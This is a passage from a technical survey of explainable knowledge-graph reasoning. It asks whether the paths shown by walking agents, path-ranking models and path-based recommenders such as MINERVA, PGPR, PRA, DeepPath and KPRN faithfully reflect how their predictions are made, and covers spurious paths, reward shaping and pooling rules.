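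Some of these changes make the path a less complete account. In *Learning to Walk with Dual Agents for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) train two agents together because single agents often get lost on long paths. One agent, GIANT, moves between clusters of similar entities. The other, DWARF, walks from entity to entity and supplies the answer. On the benchmark NELL-995, the pair reached an MRR of 0.738, compared with 0.675 for MINERVA in the same study. At every step, DWARF's history vector also draws on GIANT's. DWARF's path therefore records its own moves accurately but omits GIANT's route, which supplied some of the information behind each move.

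Researchers still use MINERVA as a test case. In *Theseus in the Graph*, Hernandez and colleagues adapted it to questions in ordinary language and compared its top path with a reference path for each question. On a graph of two families with 24 members in total (not the KINSHIP benchmark that Das and colleagues used), MINERVA ranked the right answer first for 94% of questions. But the edges of its top path overlapped with those of the reference path by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random walks scored 0.13, and the shortest route to an answer known in advance scored 0.22. On a much larger graph built from Wikidata, MINERVA was right for 88% of questions with one answer, and the overlap was 0.72.

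A path with low overlap can still be faithful, since MINERVA did follow it, and relatives are often connected by several valid routes. But an agent can evidently be right almost every time while mostly taking edges other than those the question describes.

The paths also depend on how many alternatives the graph offers. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, took two sets of questions that came with small graphs, filtered to suit the task, and put the questions back into the larger source graphs. One graph grew from 3,377 triples to 375,444, and the average number of edges leaving an entity rose from 1.5 to 5. Trained MINERVA agents then gave the expected answer much less often, and their paths agreed much less with the reference paths. In the filtered graph, an agent has few chances to leave the reference path, so following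 it there is weak evidence that the agent recognised it as the right one.

### A recommender that ranks by another score

Walking agents are also used in online shopping. *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation* (Xian, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PGPR (Policy-Guided Path Reasoning). Its graph connects Amazon customers to products, brands, categories and words from reviews. The agent starts at a customer, takes three steps and tries to end at a product the customer may want. In one example, a customer bought a shampoo that reviewers described as nourishing. The same word appeared in reviews of a conditioner, and PGPR recommended the conditioner.

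Xian and colleagues present such a path as a "genuine explanation" of the recommendation. They contrast their recommender, PGPR, with Ai and colleagues' recommender, which looks for paths only after choosing a product. They write that in PGPR "the explanations directly reflect how the decisions are generated". Their method section supports only part of this claim.

Before the agent takes any walks, Xian and colleagues train an embedding model similar to TransE. It scores a product i for a customer u as

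f(u, i) = (u + r) · i + b_i

where u, r and i are the vectors of the customer, the relation "purchase" and the product, and b_i is a number learned for each product. The formula contains no path. PGPR uses the embeddings in three places:

- **Pruning:** at each entity, a version of the score adapted to other kinds of entity removes all but the 250 most promising edges for that customer.
- **Reward:** a walk that ends at a product earns that product's score, divided by the customer's highest score for any product. Negative scores count as zero.
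- **Ranking:** after a beam search, PGPR orders the products it has reached by the same reward.

In the final stage, if several walks reach the same product, PGPR displays the one with the highest probability under the policy. It then ranks the products by their rewards, without using these probabilities.

Suppose the search reaches a conditioner by two walks, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.02, and a hand cream by one walk with probability 0.10. The embedding model's scores give the conditioner a reward of 0.9 and the hand cream 0.6. PGPR puts the conditioner first and shows the walk with probability 0.03. MINERVA's rule would put the hand cream first. If the conditioner's two walks swapped probabilities, PGPR would show the other walk, but the ranking would stay the same.

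The path does matter, because PGPR can only recommend products that the search reaches. In the clothing dataset, the search takes 125 walks per customer. About 61 of them end at a product, and together they reach about 37 different products out of 23,033. PGPR then uses the embedding score to pick the top ten from those 37. Changing the search also affects the quality of the recommendations. When Xian and colleagues kept fewer edges at the first step and more at the second, with almost the same number of walks, NDCG, a standard ranking score, rose from 5.45 to 5.93 for beauty products.

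PGPR's path is therefore a faithful record of how the search found a product. It may also be a cause of the recommendation, since a product with only one path would drop out if that path disappeared and the search found no other. But the path doesn't explain why the product ranked above the others the search reached. With the vectors held fixed, any other path to the same product would have given it the same rank. The embedding model alone would put the reached products in the same order, apart from ties between products whose negative scores count as zero.

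The embeddings also influence the search. They determine which edges the agent may take, and the reward trains it to reach products that the embedding model already scores highly. The displayed path could therefore be a route to a product that had a high score before the search began. Xian and colleagues report that using TransE directly for recommendation slightly outperforms PGPR, but they object that explanations added to such a system need not reflect the true reason for a recommendation. The same objection applies to PGPR's ranking.

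Schramm and colleagues class PGPR as interpretable, based on whether finding the path is part of making the prediction. PGPR meets this test only in part, since its paths help select the candidates but do not determine their order. *Reinforcement Recommendation Reasoning through Knowledge Graphs for Explanation Path Quality* (2022) uses the same procedure, selecting each product's path by probability and ranking the products by a separate relevance score.

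Common measures for these recommenders don't test whether the path shown is the model's real reason. In *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023) replicated PGPR and two later systems and reported fidelity, the share of recommended products that come with a path. *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (2023) counts a path as faithful if all its edges exist in the graph. This check is useful for models that write paths as text, because they can invent edges. For one such model, tested on film data, 58% of paths had no invented edges after one step, but only 6% after three. A walking agent always passes because it can only follow existing edges, so PGPR would get a perfect score even though a separate formula ranks its products.

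## Models that weigh many paths at once

MINERVA ranks an answer by a single walk, so one displayed path can account for the whole score. Other models combine many paths between two entities, and may use dozens for one prediction while the user sees one or two. How much a displayed path explains depends on how the model combines the paths.

### A weighted sum of random walks

The Path Ranking Algorithm (PRA) is an early and influential model of this kind. In *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base* (2011), Lao, Mitchell and Cohen applied it to about 500,000 triples that the program NELL had extracted from web pages. PRA learns a separate model for each relation it predicts and treats each path type as one piece of evidence.

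To measure that evidence, a walker starts at the head entity and follows the relations of the path type in order. Where several edges have the right relation, it picks one at random. The value of the path type for a candidate answer e is the probability h(e) that the walker ends there. The candidate's score is a weighted sum over all n path types:

score(e) = θ₁h₁(e) + θ₂h₂(e) + … + θₙhₙ(e)

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits the weights θ to examples of true and false triples.

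From Ana, the path types ⟨employed by, based in⟩ and ⟨born in, located in⟩ each lead to France with probability 1, and ⟨employed by, has office in⟩ and ⟨speaks, official in⟩ each lead to Spain with probability 1. If the weights are 2.0 and 0.5 for the France paths and 0.4 and 0.1 for the Spain paths, France scores 2.5, of which the path through Orbis contributes 2.0, and Spain scores 0.5. If the graph listed all of the roughly twenty countries where Spanish is official, the walker would reach each from Ana's language with probability 1/20, so her language would add 0.005 to Spain's score instead of 0.1.

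These contributions are exact, so a list of every path type with its contribution would fully record the calculation. Schramm and colleagues call PRA a white box for this reason. But the list can be long. For each prediction task, NELL's graph had an average of 15,376 possible path types of up to three steps. Lao and colleagues kept only those that a walker could follow from at least 1% of the training queries and that reached a correct answer at least once, which left 136. The regression gave about half of these a weight of zero, leaving 63.

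PRA can make predictions for more queries in large part because it uses many paths. Lao and colleagues compared it on eight relations with NELL's existing rule learner, which used a few precise rules. Human raters judged the two systems' top ten predictions about equally accurate, at 79% for PRA and 76% for the rule learner. Over the top 100, PRA's precision was 67% and the rule learner's was 38%, largely because the rules applied to few queries.

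A reader can treat each weighted path type as a rule of thumb. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example that a person probably attended a college if the sports team that drafted them is from that college. Other path types with high weights are less informative about the person. One of PRA's two strongest path types for predicting an athlete's league goes from the athlete to the category "professional athlete", then to any athlete in that category, and then to that athlete's league. For the football player Hines Ward, the walker reaches each league with a probability equal to that league's share of the athletes in the graph.

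Lao and colleagues describe this as a prior probability, useful in combination with other evidence but not precise by itself. Its weight is justified, since always guessing the most common league would be right for 60% of athletes. But if a system displayed the path from Ward through "professional athlete" and Eli Manning to the NFL, a user might think Manning was relevant to Ward, when he is only one of the many athletes whose leagues the walker could reach. Six of the sixteen strongest path types that Lao and colleagues list work like priors.

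### DeepPath: the agent finds the evidence

PRA finds its path types by random walks. Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017), in *DeepPath*, trained an agent to find them instead. The agent's input at each step is

(e_t, e_target − e_t)

where e_t is the vector of the current entity and e_target is the vector of the answer. TransE supplies these vectors. The agent chooses a relation to follow, and stays where it is if the current entity has no such edge. Training rewards it for reaching the target, with further terms for short and varied paths.

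For the relation "works in", the agent would train on known pairs of people and countries and search for routes between them. Xiong and colleagues then keep the path types it finds, such as ⟨employed by, based in⟩, and use them much as PRA does. For a given person and candidate country, a program assigns each path type a 1 if it connects the two and a 0 if it doesn't, and a linear model computes a weighted sum of these values. DeepPath used about 20 path types per relation, compared with 137 for PRA, and ranked answers better on average on both of its benchmarks.

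In Xiong and colleagues' paper on DeepPath, the predictions come from the path types. TransE provides the agent's vectors and also appears separately as a competing method. Schramm and colleagues fault DeepPath for separating pathfinding from prediction, but they describe a different system, in which TransE predicts the tail entity and the agent then looks for a path to it.

Part of the criticism still applies. The agent's search and the ranking of answers are separate stages, and the ranking does not use the agent's policy. The record of how the model found an answer is therefore the path types that connected the pair, with their weights, and not a walk that the agent took towards a known answer. If ⟨employed by, based in⟩ adds the most to France's score, the path through Orbis faithfully records the largest term in the sum, as it would in PRA.

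DeepPath's values of 0 and 1 also lose some information about the strength of the evidence. One of its path types for predicting an athlete's team goes from the athlete to their sport, then to any team that plays it. Every such team gets the value 1, whether there are five or 500, whereas PRA's walker would divide its probability among them.

### How a network turns a path into a score

PRA and DeepPath treat every path type as a separate feature, so learning that ⟨employed by, based in⟩ is good evidence does not carry over to a similar type such as ⟨works for, headquartered in⟩. *Compositional Vector Space Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Neelakantan, Roth and McCallum, 2015) addressed this by computing a vector for each path from the vectors of its relations. Relations with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so similar paths get similar scores, even if a path type never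 occurred in training.

They used a recurrent neural network, the kind of network that serves as MINERVA's memory. Their model needed a separate network for every relation it predicted. Das, Neelakantan and colleagues (2016), in *Chains of Reasoning over Entities, Relations, and Text using Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained one network for all of them, with the update

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t−1} + W_r r_t)

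Here r_t is the vector of the relation at step t, h_{t−1} represents the path so far, and W_h and W_r are learned weights. The final h is the vector for the whole path. The model scores the path by taking the dot product of this vector and the query relation's vector, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose W_h halves every number and W_r leaves every number unchanged. Let "employed by" be (2, 0), "based in" be (1, 1) and the query relation "works in" be (1.5, −1). After the first step, the path's vector is (2, 0). The second step halves this to (1, 0) and adds (1, 1), which gives (2, 1). Neither number is negative, so ReLU has no effect. The score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2.0.

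This calculation uses no information about Ana, Orbis or France beyond the fact that a path connects them, so every path of the type ⟨employed by, based in⟩ scores 2.0. Das, Neelakantan and colleagues give an example where this fails. JFK airport and Yankee Stadium are both located in New York City, which is located in New York State, so when the query asks which area an airport serves, the network rates the stadium as highly as the airport.

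They therefore added vectors for the types of the entities on the path. This raised mean average precision (MAP), a ranking score out of 100, from 70.1 to 73.3, but it also made the displayed path a less complete account of the model's reason. With relations alone, a high score can only come from the path type, much as if the network were applying a rule. With entity types included, it could also come from the kind of company that Orbis is, and the user can't tell which of the two produced it.

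### Pooling the scores

Both recurrent models score paths that a program has already collected between the head entity and a candidate, rather than walking the graph to find an answer. In the dataset that Das, Neelakantan and colleagues used, a pair of entities had about 59 paths on average. A rule called pooling reduces the path scores to a single number, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability.

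Suppose that three paths connect Ana to France. The path through Orbis scores 2.0, the path through Lille 1.8, and the four-step path through her language −1. Three pooling rules give different results:

| Pooling rule | All three paths | Orbis path alone | Without the Orbis path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 0.93 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Log-sum-exp | 2.63 | 2.0 | 1.86 |

Neelakantan and colleagues use the maximum, assuming that the unknown path that supports a fact is the one with the highest score. The Orbis path then accounts for the entire score, since the other two paths contribute nothing. But it is a weak cause of that score, because removing it lets the Lille path take its place and lowers the score by only 0.2. Lin and colleagues use the maximum for agents that walk the graph. They found that it worked better than ranking the beam search results directly, since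 many of those results were repetitions.

When the model takes the mean of the path scores, every path affects the result, including bad ones. Removing the Orbis path lowers the score by 0.53, while removing the four-step path raises it by 0.97, from 0.93 to 1.9. A system that displays only the highest-scoring path would therefore leave out the path with the largest effect. The Orbis path is part of the record and one of the causes of the score, but a user who saw only that path would expect a score of 2.0.

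Log-sum-exp raises e to the power of each score, adds the results and takes the logarithm:

log(e^2.0 + e^1.8 + e^−1) = log(7.4 + 6.0 + 0.4) = 2.63

Because the model applies a sigmoid to the logarithm of the sum, the sum equals the odds that the triple is true. Here the odds are 13.8 to 1, a probability of 93%. The Orbis path supplies 7.4 of the 13.8, or about 54%. Without it, the odds would be 6.4 to 1. The path faithfully records one part of the score, and its causal role is proportional to its share, which a system could display beside it.

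The Orbis path's share of the odds shrinks as more paths are added. If Ana and France had 59 paths and all but the best two scored −1, the Orbis path would supply about 21%, while the 57 low-scoring paths together would supply 61%. Log-sum-exp also never lets a path lower an answer's score, since e to any power is positive.

Das, Neelakantan and colleagues compared the rules on the same network. Log-sum-exp reached a MAP of 70.1, the maximum 68.8, an average of only the top few scores 68.2, and the mean 55.8. Using the maximum so that one path accounts for the whole score would therefore have lowered MAP by 1.3 points. The researchers attribute part of the difference to training. The maximum adjusts the network only through the top path, which is essentially random at first, while log-sum-exp adjusts it through every path in proportion to that path's share.

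Combining a network with another model complicates the explanation further. Neelakantan and colleagues' network reached a MAP of 57.0 on its own. They got their best result, 61.2, by adding its ranking to that of a PRA-style classifier that also considers pairs of neighbouring relations. The network's top path accounts only for the network's ranking, not the classifier's.

None of the pooling rules affects whether a path faithfully explains the model's answer. Each rule starts from the Orbis path's score of 2.0, regardless of why the network assigned it.

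### Pooling in a recommender

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs for Recommendation*, introduced a similar model for films and music, the Knowledge-aware Path Recurrent Network (KPRN). It takes the paths of up to six steps between a user and an item. At each step, an LSTM receives vectors for the entity, the entity's type and the relation to the next entity. Two more layers convert the LSTM's final state into a score, and KPRN pools the scores with an adjustable form of log-sum-exp:

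g = log Σ_k exp(s_k / γ)

The setting γ controls how much the highest-scoring path dominates. For paths with scores of 2.0, 1.8 and −1, the top path gets 88% of the weight at γ = 0.1, 54% at γ = 1 and 37% at γ = 10. Wang and colleagues tried four values on film data. KPRN ranked films most accurately at γ = 1, and less accurately at settings that let one path dominate.

They state that a very large γ turns the rule into an average. But their formula doesn't divide by the number of paths, so as γ grows, g approaches the logarithm of that number. With γ at 10, an item with the three paths above gets 1.20, while an item with six paths that all score −1 gets 1.69. The second item would rank higher because it has more paths, which no single path could show.

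Wang and colleagues illustrate KPRN's explanations with its recommendation of *Shakespeare in Love* to one viewer. They show three paths with normalized scores and describe one, which runs through another viewer, as making a high contribution of 0.356. If the three scores add up to 1, an equal share would be 0.333, so this path contributed only slightly more than average. They suggest two explanations for the recommendation: the viewer had watched *Rush Hour*, which shares an actor with the film, or the film is similar to *Titanic*. Neither explanation mentions the other viewer. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the recommendation depended on any of these paths.

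Training KPRN without relation vectors lowered the share of tests in which the right item ranked among the top five from 0.676 to 0.635 for films, but only from 0.717 to 0.712 for music. The music recommender can therefore do almost as well without information about whether Ed Sheeran sang a song or wrote it. The explanation "sung by Ed Sheeran" may specify a detail that hardly affected the ranking. This is indirect evidence, since the full model may still use relations that it could do without.

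### Attention weights as path scores

Many recommenders combine paths before scoring them. They compute a weight for each path's vector, add up the weighted vectors, and calculate a score from the sum. The weights are called attention weights and usually add up to 1. Schramm and colleagues list attention weights alongside rules and paths as a form of explanation. The survey *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that uses attention at each step to filter an entity's neighbours, and it describes graph paths in general as having a "structured and causal character".

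An attention weight accurately shows how much the model scales a path's vector, but it may not match the path's effect on the score. Suppose the Orbis path has a weight of 0.7 and the Lille path 0.3. The later layers may add 0.1 to the score per unit of weight on the Orbis vector and 1.0 per unit on the Lille vector. The Orbis path then contributes 0.07 and the Lille path 0.30. KPRN's pooling avoids this problem because it weights the path scores directly, and no later layers can change their relative effects.

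Recommender research has seldom checked for such mismatches. In *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) call the fidelity of explanations "critically underexplored" in the field. Li, Sun and colleagues did check path explanations in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024). They built a recommender with attention over paths and compared its attention weights with counterfactual weights, which measure how much the score drops when a path changes.

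Two methods give paths counterfactual weights. One searches for a small change to a path's vector that lowers the recommendation score, and uses the size of the drop as the path's weight. The other trains an agent to replace entities on the paths with others of the same type, and rewards it for causing a large drop with few replacements. Both methods are post hoc, and both judge a path's faithfulness by whether it causes the score.

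To test the selected paths, Li and colleagues gave the recommender only those paths and compared its new score with the original. The table shows the mean squared error, where 0 means that the selected paths reproduce the score exactly:

| Dataset | Random paths | Attention | Changed vectors | Replaced entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.998 | 0.661 | 0.333 | 0.261 |
| Automotive products | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
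| Toys and games | 0.337 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| Films | 0.492 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |

For automotive products, the paths with high attention weights reproduced the score no better than random paths, but for films they did far better. Attention weights can thus be a reasonable guide to which paths the score depends on in one dataset and useless in another, and a user can't tell from the weights which is the case. The counterfactual methods did better on all four datasets, but the test favored them because they choose paths by their effect on the same score it measures. They also selected between 10 and 37 paths on average, far more than a typical display would show.

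Li and colleagues' other tests are weaker evidence about faithfulness. They repeated the training ten times and tracked the weights of 100 paths. All the counterfactual weights stayed nearly the same, but only 16% of the attention weights did. Unstable weights are awkward to show to customers, but they may still be faithful, because retraining may change which paths the recommender relies on.

In another test, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant path, for example one from a distant user. The attention weights didn't distinguish it from the real paths, but the counterfactual weights did better. They argue that an irrelevant path should have a low weight. That is right for a plausible explanation, but if the recommender used the irrelevant path, a faithful explanation would have to give it a high weight.

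They also object that attention favours common, uninformative paths. In one case, it gave a path through the broad category "musical instrument" as much weight as a more specific path, although the broad path's counterfactual weight was about a quarter of the specific one's. *PAGSL* (2026), which recommends scholars to one another, removes such paths. It drops highly connected scholars, whose paths run through broad fields such as statistics, so that the final explanation runs through narrower fields such as the Internet of Things. This gives the user a more informative path, but it hides the cause of the recommendation if the recommendation depended on the broad fields.

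## Right answers reached by irrelevant paths

A walking agent's reward depends only on where it stops, so a sound path and a lucky path to the same entity earn the same. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with the query (Obama, born in, ?). The correct answer is Hawaii, and an agent can reach it like this:

Obama → endorsed by → McCain → lives in → U.S. → located in⁻¹ → Hawaii

(The graph is an illustration. In reality, McCain ran against Obama in 2008.) Every edge exists in the graph, but an endorsement isn't evidence of where someone was born, and the last step could as easily have led to any of the other 49 states. This is a spurious path, meaning one that reaches a correct answer without supporting it. Suppose the graph also records that Obama was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in Hawaii. The walk through Honolulu is a good reason for the answer, but MINERVA gives both walks a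 reward of 1.

### How an early lucky path takes over

REINFORCE learns from walks that it samples from the current policy, so the more probable a path already is, the more often training reinforces it. Averaged over many samples, the update moves the weights in the direction

Σ_τ π(τ) × R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

where τ runs over all paths from the head entity and π(τ) is the probability of the whole path. Two paths that both earn a reward of 1 are therefore reinforced in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

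In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in a different task. Their network turns instructions, such as "move the man in the yellow hat", into short programs, and it receives a reward if the program produces the right final scene. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right scene, but almost all of them were spurious, meaning they didn't express what the instruction meant. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, about 99% of the training update goes to the spurious program.

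The same arithmetic applies to Obama. Suppose the policy gives the McCain path a probability of 0.2, the Honolulu path 0.02 and a path to a wrong answer 0.78. To keep the example simple, let each whole path have its own score in one softmax. The average change in a path's score is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.22:

- McCain path: 0.2 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.156
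- Honolulu path: 0.02 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.016
- wrong answer: 0.78 × (0 − 0.22) = −0.172

After one such update, the probabilities are about 0.257, 0.022 and 0.721. Both correct paths have become more probable, but the McCain path is now 11.5 times as probable as the Honolulu path, up from 10. The updates shrink towards zero as the average reward approaches 1, and by then the McCain path has nearly all the probability. Sampling adds to the problem because, with 20 walks per query, there is a two-in-three chance that none takes the Honolulu path, and the agent then learns nothing about it.

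Lin and colleagues expect agents to find spurious paths first because these usually outnumber the relevant ones. Entities with many edges make the imbalance worse. In a graph with inverse edges, an entity with 10 neighbours connects 90 ordered pairs of them by two-step paths, and one with 1,000 neighbours connects 999,000. An agent could go from Obama to almost anyone he has met, then to the U.S. and on to Hawaii, but few paths bear on his birthplace.

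Training on many queries gives some protection against learning irrelevant paths. Guu and colleagues note that correct programs follow a consistent pattern across examples, so their updates add up, while the updates from spurious programs may cancel out. This should weaken the McCain path, since ⟨endorsed by, lives in, located in⁻¹⟩ would take most other people to states where they weren't born. But the protection fails when a weak path type often reaches the right answer by coincidence, as a path through birthplace does for people who never moved away. It can also fail when an agent has entity vectors, because the agent can store what worked for a particular person or place.

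### Shaping the reward for missing answers

The reward can also produce false negatives. If a walk ends at a true answer that the training graph lacks, the reward is 0, and the agent becomes less likely to follow the edges on that path, even if the path is excellent.

Lin and colleagues' remedy is reward shaping, which uses a trained embedding model to estimate whether an unrecorded answer is true:

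R = R_b + (1 − R_b) × f(e_s, r_q, e_T)

R_b is the usual reward of 1 or 0, and f is the embedding model's score for the triple of the head entity e_s, the query relation r_q and the entity e_T where the walk ended. R is 1 if the graph contains that triple and equals f otherwise.

Suppose Ana speaks French but the graph lists only Spanish, and the baseline b is 0.7. Without shaping, a walk to French counts for 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, the same as a walk to Cologne. With shaping, if f is 0.8 for French and 0.05 for Cologne, the walk to French counts for 0.8 − 0.7 = +0.1 and the walk to Cologne for 0.05 − 0.7 = −0.65.

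However, f depends on the query relation and the two ends of the path, not on the steps between them, so the McCain path and the Honolulu path still each receive a reward of 1. Shaping addresses false negatives but doesn't separate good paths from spurious ones that reach the same entity. It can also reward a spurious path to a wrong answer if the embedding model scores that answer highly.

### Blocking edges at random

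For spurious paths, Lin and colleagues propose action dropout. While the agent samples walks in training, a random mask blocks some of the edges at each step:

π̃(a) ∝ π(a) × m_a + ε, where m_a is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise

The agent samples from π̃ instead of π. If the mask blocks every edge, the small number ε makes the agent choose among them with equal probability. The update still uses the gradient of the original policy.

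Suppose two edges leave an entity, and the policy gives probability 0.9 to the start of a spurious path and 0.1 to the start of a good one. With α = 0.5, four masks are equally likely. The agent takes the good edge with probability 0.1 if both edges are open, 1 if only the good one is, 0 if only the spurious one is, and 0.5 if neither is. On average, it takes the good edge 40% of the time instead of 10%. The mask blocks good and spurious paths equally often. It only keeps a path favoured early in training from shutting out the others, so the agent has a chance to learn which path types also work on other queries.

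Lin and colleagues removed each technique in turn and measured MRR on validation data. WN18RR is a graph of relations between English words.

| Dataset | Edges per entity | Dropout rate α | Both techniques | Without shaping | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 85 | 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.654 |
| UMLS | 39 | 0.95 | 0.730 | 0.677 | 0.613 |
| FB15K-237 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.351 | 0.310 |
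| NELL-995 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.761 |
| WN18RR | 2 | 0.1 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.391 |

Dropout helped on every graph, and the densely connected graphs needed the highest rates, as we would expect if highly connected entities produce spurious paths. Shaping helped on three graphs, made almost no difference on NELL-995 and hurt performance on WN18RR. On FB15K-237, removing shaping lowered MRR by 13% for relations that usually have several correct answers, but by only 3% for the others. This fits the idea that shaping corrects for false negatives, since a query with many answers is more likely to have some missing. On NELL-995, though, both techniques hurt performance on relations with several answers.

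These figures measure accuracy. Lin and colleagues also found that dropout increased the number of distinct paths the agents explored, but they didn't check whether the agents ended up with fewer spurious paths. *Path Spuriousness-aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that they didn't. Its score for a path is the share of walks from the same head entity, along the same relations, that end at a correct answer. Lin and colleagues' agent had a higher MRR than MINERVA on four of five graphs, but its paths scored lower on four of five, by 1.3 to 6.9 points out of 100. Early in the agent's training, its path score fell as its accuracy rose. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout, because the agent also uses shaping.

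### Rewarding the path itself

A more direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the path. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Collaborative Agents with Rule Guidance for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, do this with RuleGuider. A separate program, AnyBURL, first mines rules from the graph and estimates the confidence of each. Two agents then walk together, one choosing relations and the other entities, and their reward is

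R = λ × R_r + (1 − λ) × R_h

R_r is the confidence of the rule that matches the path, and R_h is Lin and colleagues' shaped reward for the answer. Lei and colleagues set λ to 0.65 on WN18RR, where the mined rules are good, and to 0.1 on FB15K-237 and NELL-995. For a rule with a confidence of 0.8, and leaving out smoothing and any credit from the embedding model, the rewards are:

| Walk | λ = 0.65 | λ = 0.1 |
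|---|---|---|
| Right answer, follows the rule | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Right answer, matches no rule | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, follows the rule | 0.52 | 0.08 |

When λ is 0.65, following a good rule to a wrong answer brings more reward than reaching the right answer by luck. At 0.1, a spurious path receives only 0.08 less reward than a good one, so training only weakly discourages it.

Lei and colleagues train RuleGuider's relation agent on rule confidence alone, then train both agents on the combined reward. Between the end of the first phase and the end of the second, the share of top predictions that followed a mined rule fell from 69% to 41% on WN18RR, from 45% to 25% on NELL-995, and from 46% to 42% on FB15K-237. They describe this as abandoning "a few rules" to improve accuracy, which understates the change on WN18RR and NELL-995. A path that matches no mined rule isn't necessarily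 spurious, but once correct answers were also rewarded, the agents often left paths that had independent support. Even so, people preferred RuleGuider's paths to those from Lin and colleagues' agent in 63% of comparisons, and its test accuracy was as good or slightly better.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, have the model learn which paths are good. They criticize MINERVA for giving every successful path the same reward. Their model, DIVA, receives both entities and predicts the relation between them, so it works on a different form of the problem. It treats the path L as a hidden variable, something that explains the data but that nobody has labelled:

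p(r | e_s, e_d) = Σ_L p(L | e_s, e_d) × p(r | L)

One network, the path finder, supplies the probability of each path between the head e_s and the tail e_d. Another, the path reasoner, gives the probability that a path implies the relation r. Because a large graph has too many paths to sum over, Chen and colleagues maximize a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability:

E_{L∼q} [log p(r | L)] − KL(q(L | r, e_s, e_d) ‖ p(L | e_s, e_d))

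The distribution q comes from a third network, which is given the relation before it looks for paths. The path finder has to work without knowing the relation, so it learns to imitate q, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A large KL term made the training of q unstable, so Chen and colleagues set its weight to 0 when training q. The reward for q is then log p(r | L). If the path reasoner gives "born in" a probability of 0.6 for the Honolulu path and 0.02 for the McCain path, the rewards for finding them are about −0.5 and −3.9.

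The path reasoner can learn this difference because training includes pairs of entities with no relation between them. The McCain path type connects people to many states where they weren't born, so it should get a low probability. DIVA scored a mean average precision of 59.8 on 20 Freebase relations, compared with 55.2 for MINERVA. The two scored about the same on NELL-995.

A learned path scorer still makes mistakes. When DIVA was asked for Nikolai Zherdev's team, it followed a path through his home stadium to another team that plays there, the New York Giants, and scored this path 0.98. It scored the same type of path to the correct team, the Rangers, 0.72. Sharing a stadium is a good clue in a graph where most stadiums have one team, but it fails for stadiums that have several.

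### Spurious paths in question answering

Researchers who train language models to answer questions from a graph run into the same problem, because they often treat any path from the question's entity to the answer as a correct example. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) points out that, for the question of which countries border Spain, the path from Spain to the euro to Portugal reaches a correct answer through a shared currency. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) found that the shortest paths to an answer often leave out facts that the question requires, but that some shortcuts are valid reasoning, so a path that differs from the reference isn't always spurious.

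Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, measured how little one can tell about the path from the answer. For questions with several paths to a correct answer, they ranked the paths by how closely the entities each one retrieves match the full set of correct answers. The reference path ranked first for 71% of questions in the fairly simple WebQSP set, but for only 22% in the harder CWQ.

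Their alternative learns a score for each path type, given the question. It groups all the path types that reach the same answer and requires only that the group as a whole predict the answer. It also penalizes each path type by its impurity, the share of the entities it retrieves that are wrong. If the McCain path type retrieves all fifty states, its impurity is 49/50, while that of the Honolulu path type is 0. Impurity can't distinguish two path types that retrieve the same entities, as can happen when a question asks for the nationality of someone's sibling, because the person usually has the same nationality. The scorer has to learn from other questions that the word "sibling" matters. The scorer ranked the reference path first for 90% of questions in WebQSP and 72% in CWQ.

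Gao and colleagues then used this score as a reward for a language model that proposes path types. When they replaced this reward in the final stage of training with one for reaching the answer, accuracy on CWQ fell from 62.8 to 61.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. When they skipped that stage, accuracy was 61.5.

Other systems use a language model to judge the paths. *Explore-on-Graph* (2026) uses the judge to remove unrelated paths before rewarding agreement with the remaining ones. In *Clearing the FoG* (2026), the judge checks each path against every condition in the question. If the question is who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999, it rejects a path that links people to the office without checking the year.

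### Does an opaque reward spoil the explanation?

Bhowmik and de Melo (2020), in *Explainable Link Prediction for Emerging Entities in Knowledge Graphs*, write that the paths of walking agents are explainable "if reward shaping is omitted". They don't argue for this condition, and their own agent, which they also call explainable, uses shaping. They stress that the embedding model "plays no role during inference", that is, when the agent answers a query. Without shaping, their agent's MRR fell by between 0.006 and 0.041 on three graphs, so meeting the condition would reduce accuracy.

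Reward shaping, like the reward in the shopping recommender PGPR, trains the agent to reach entities that an opaque embedding model scores highly. The agent may then mostly reproduce that model's answers and add a path to each, in which case the path would not show the real source of the prediction.

PGPR also ranks its products by the embedding score, while a shaped agent doesn't use that score to answer. If we deleted the embedding model after training, the shaped agent would take the same walks and give the same answers.

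The displayed path is faithful as a record of what the agent did, because the agent followed that path to its answer, whatever reward it was trained on.

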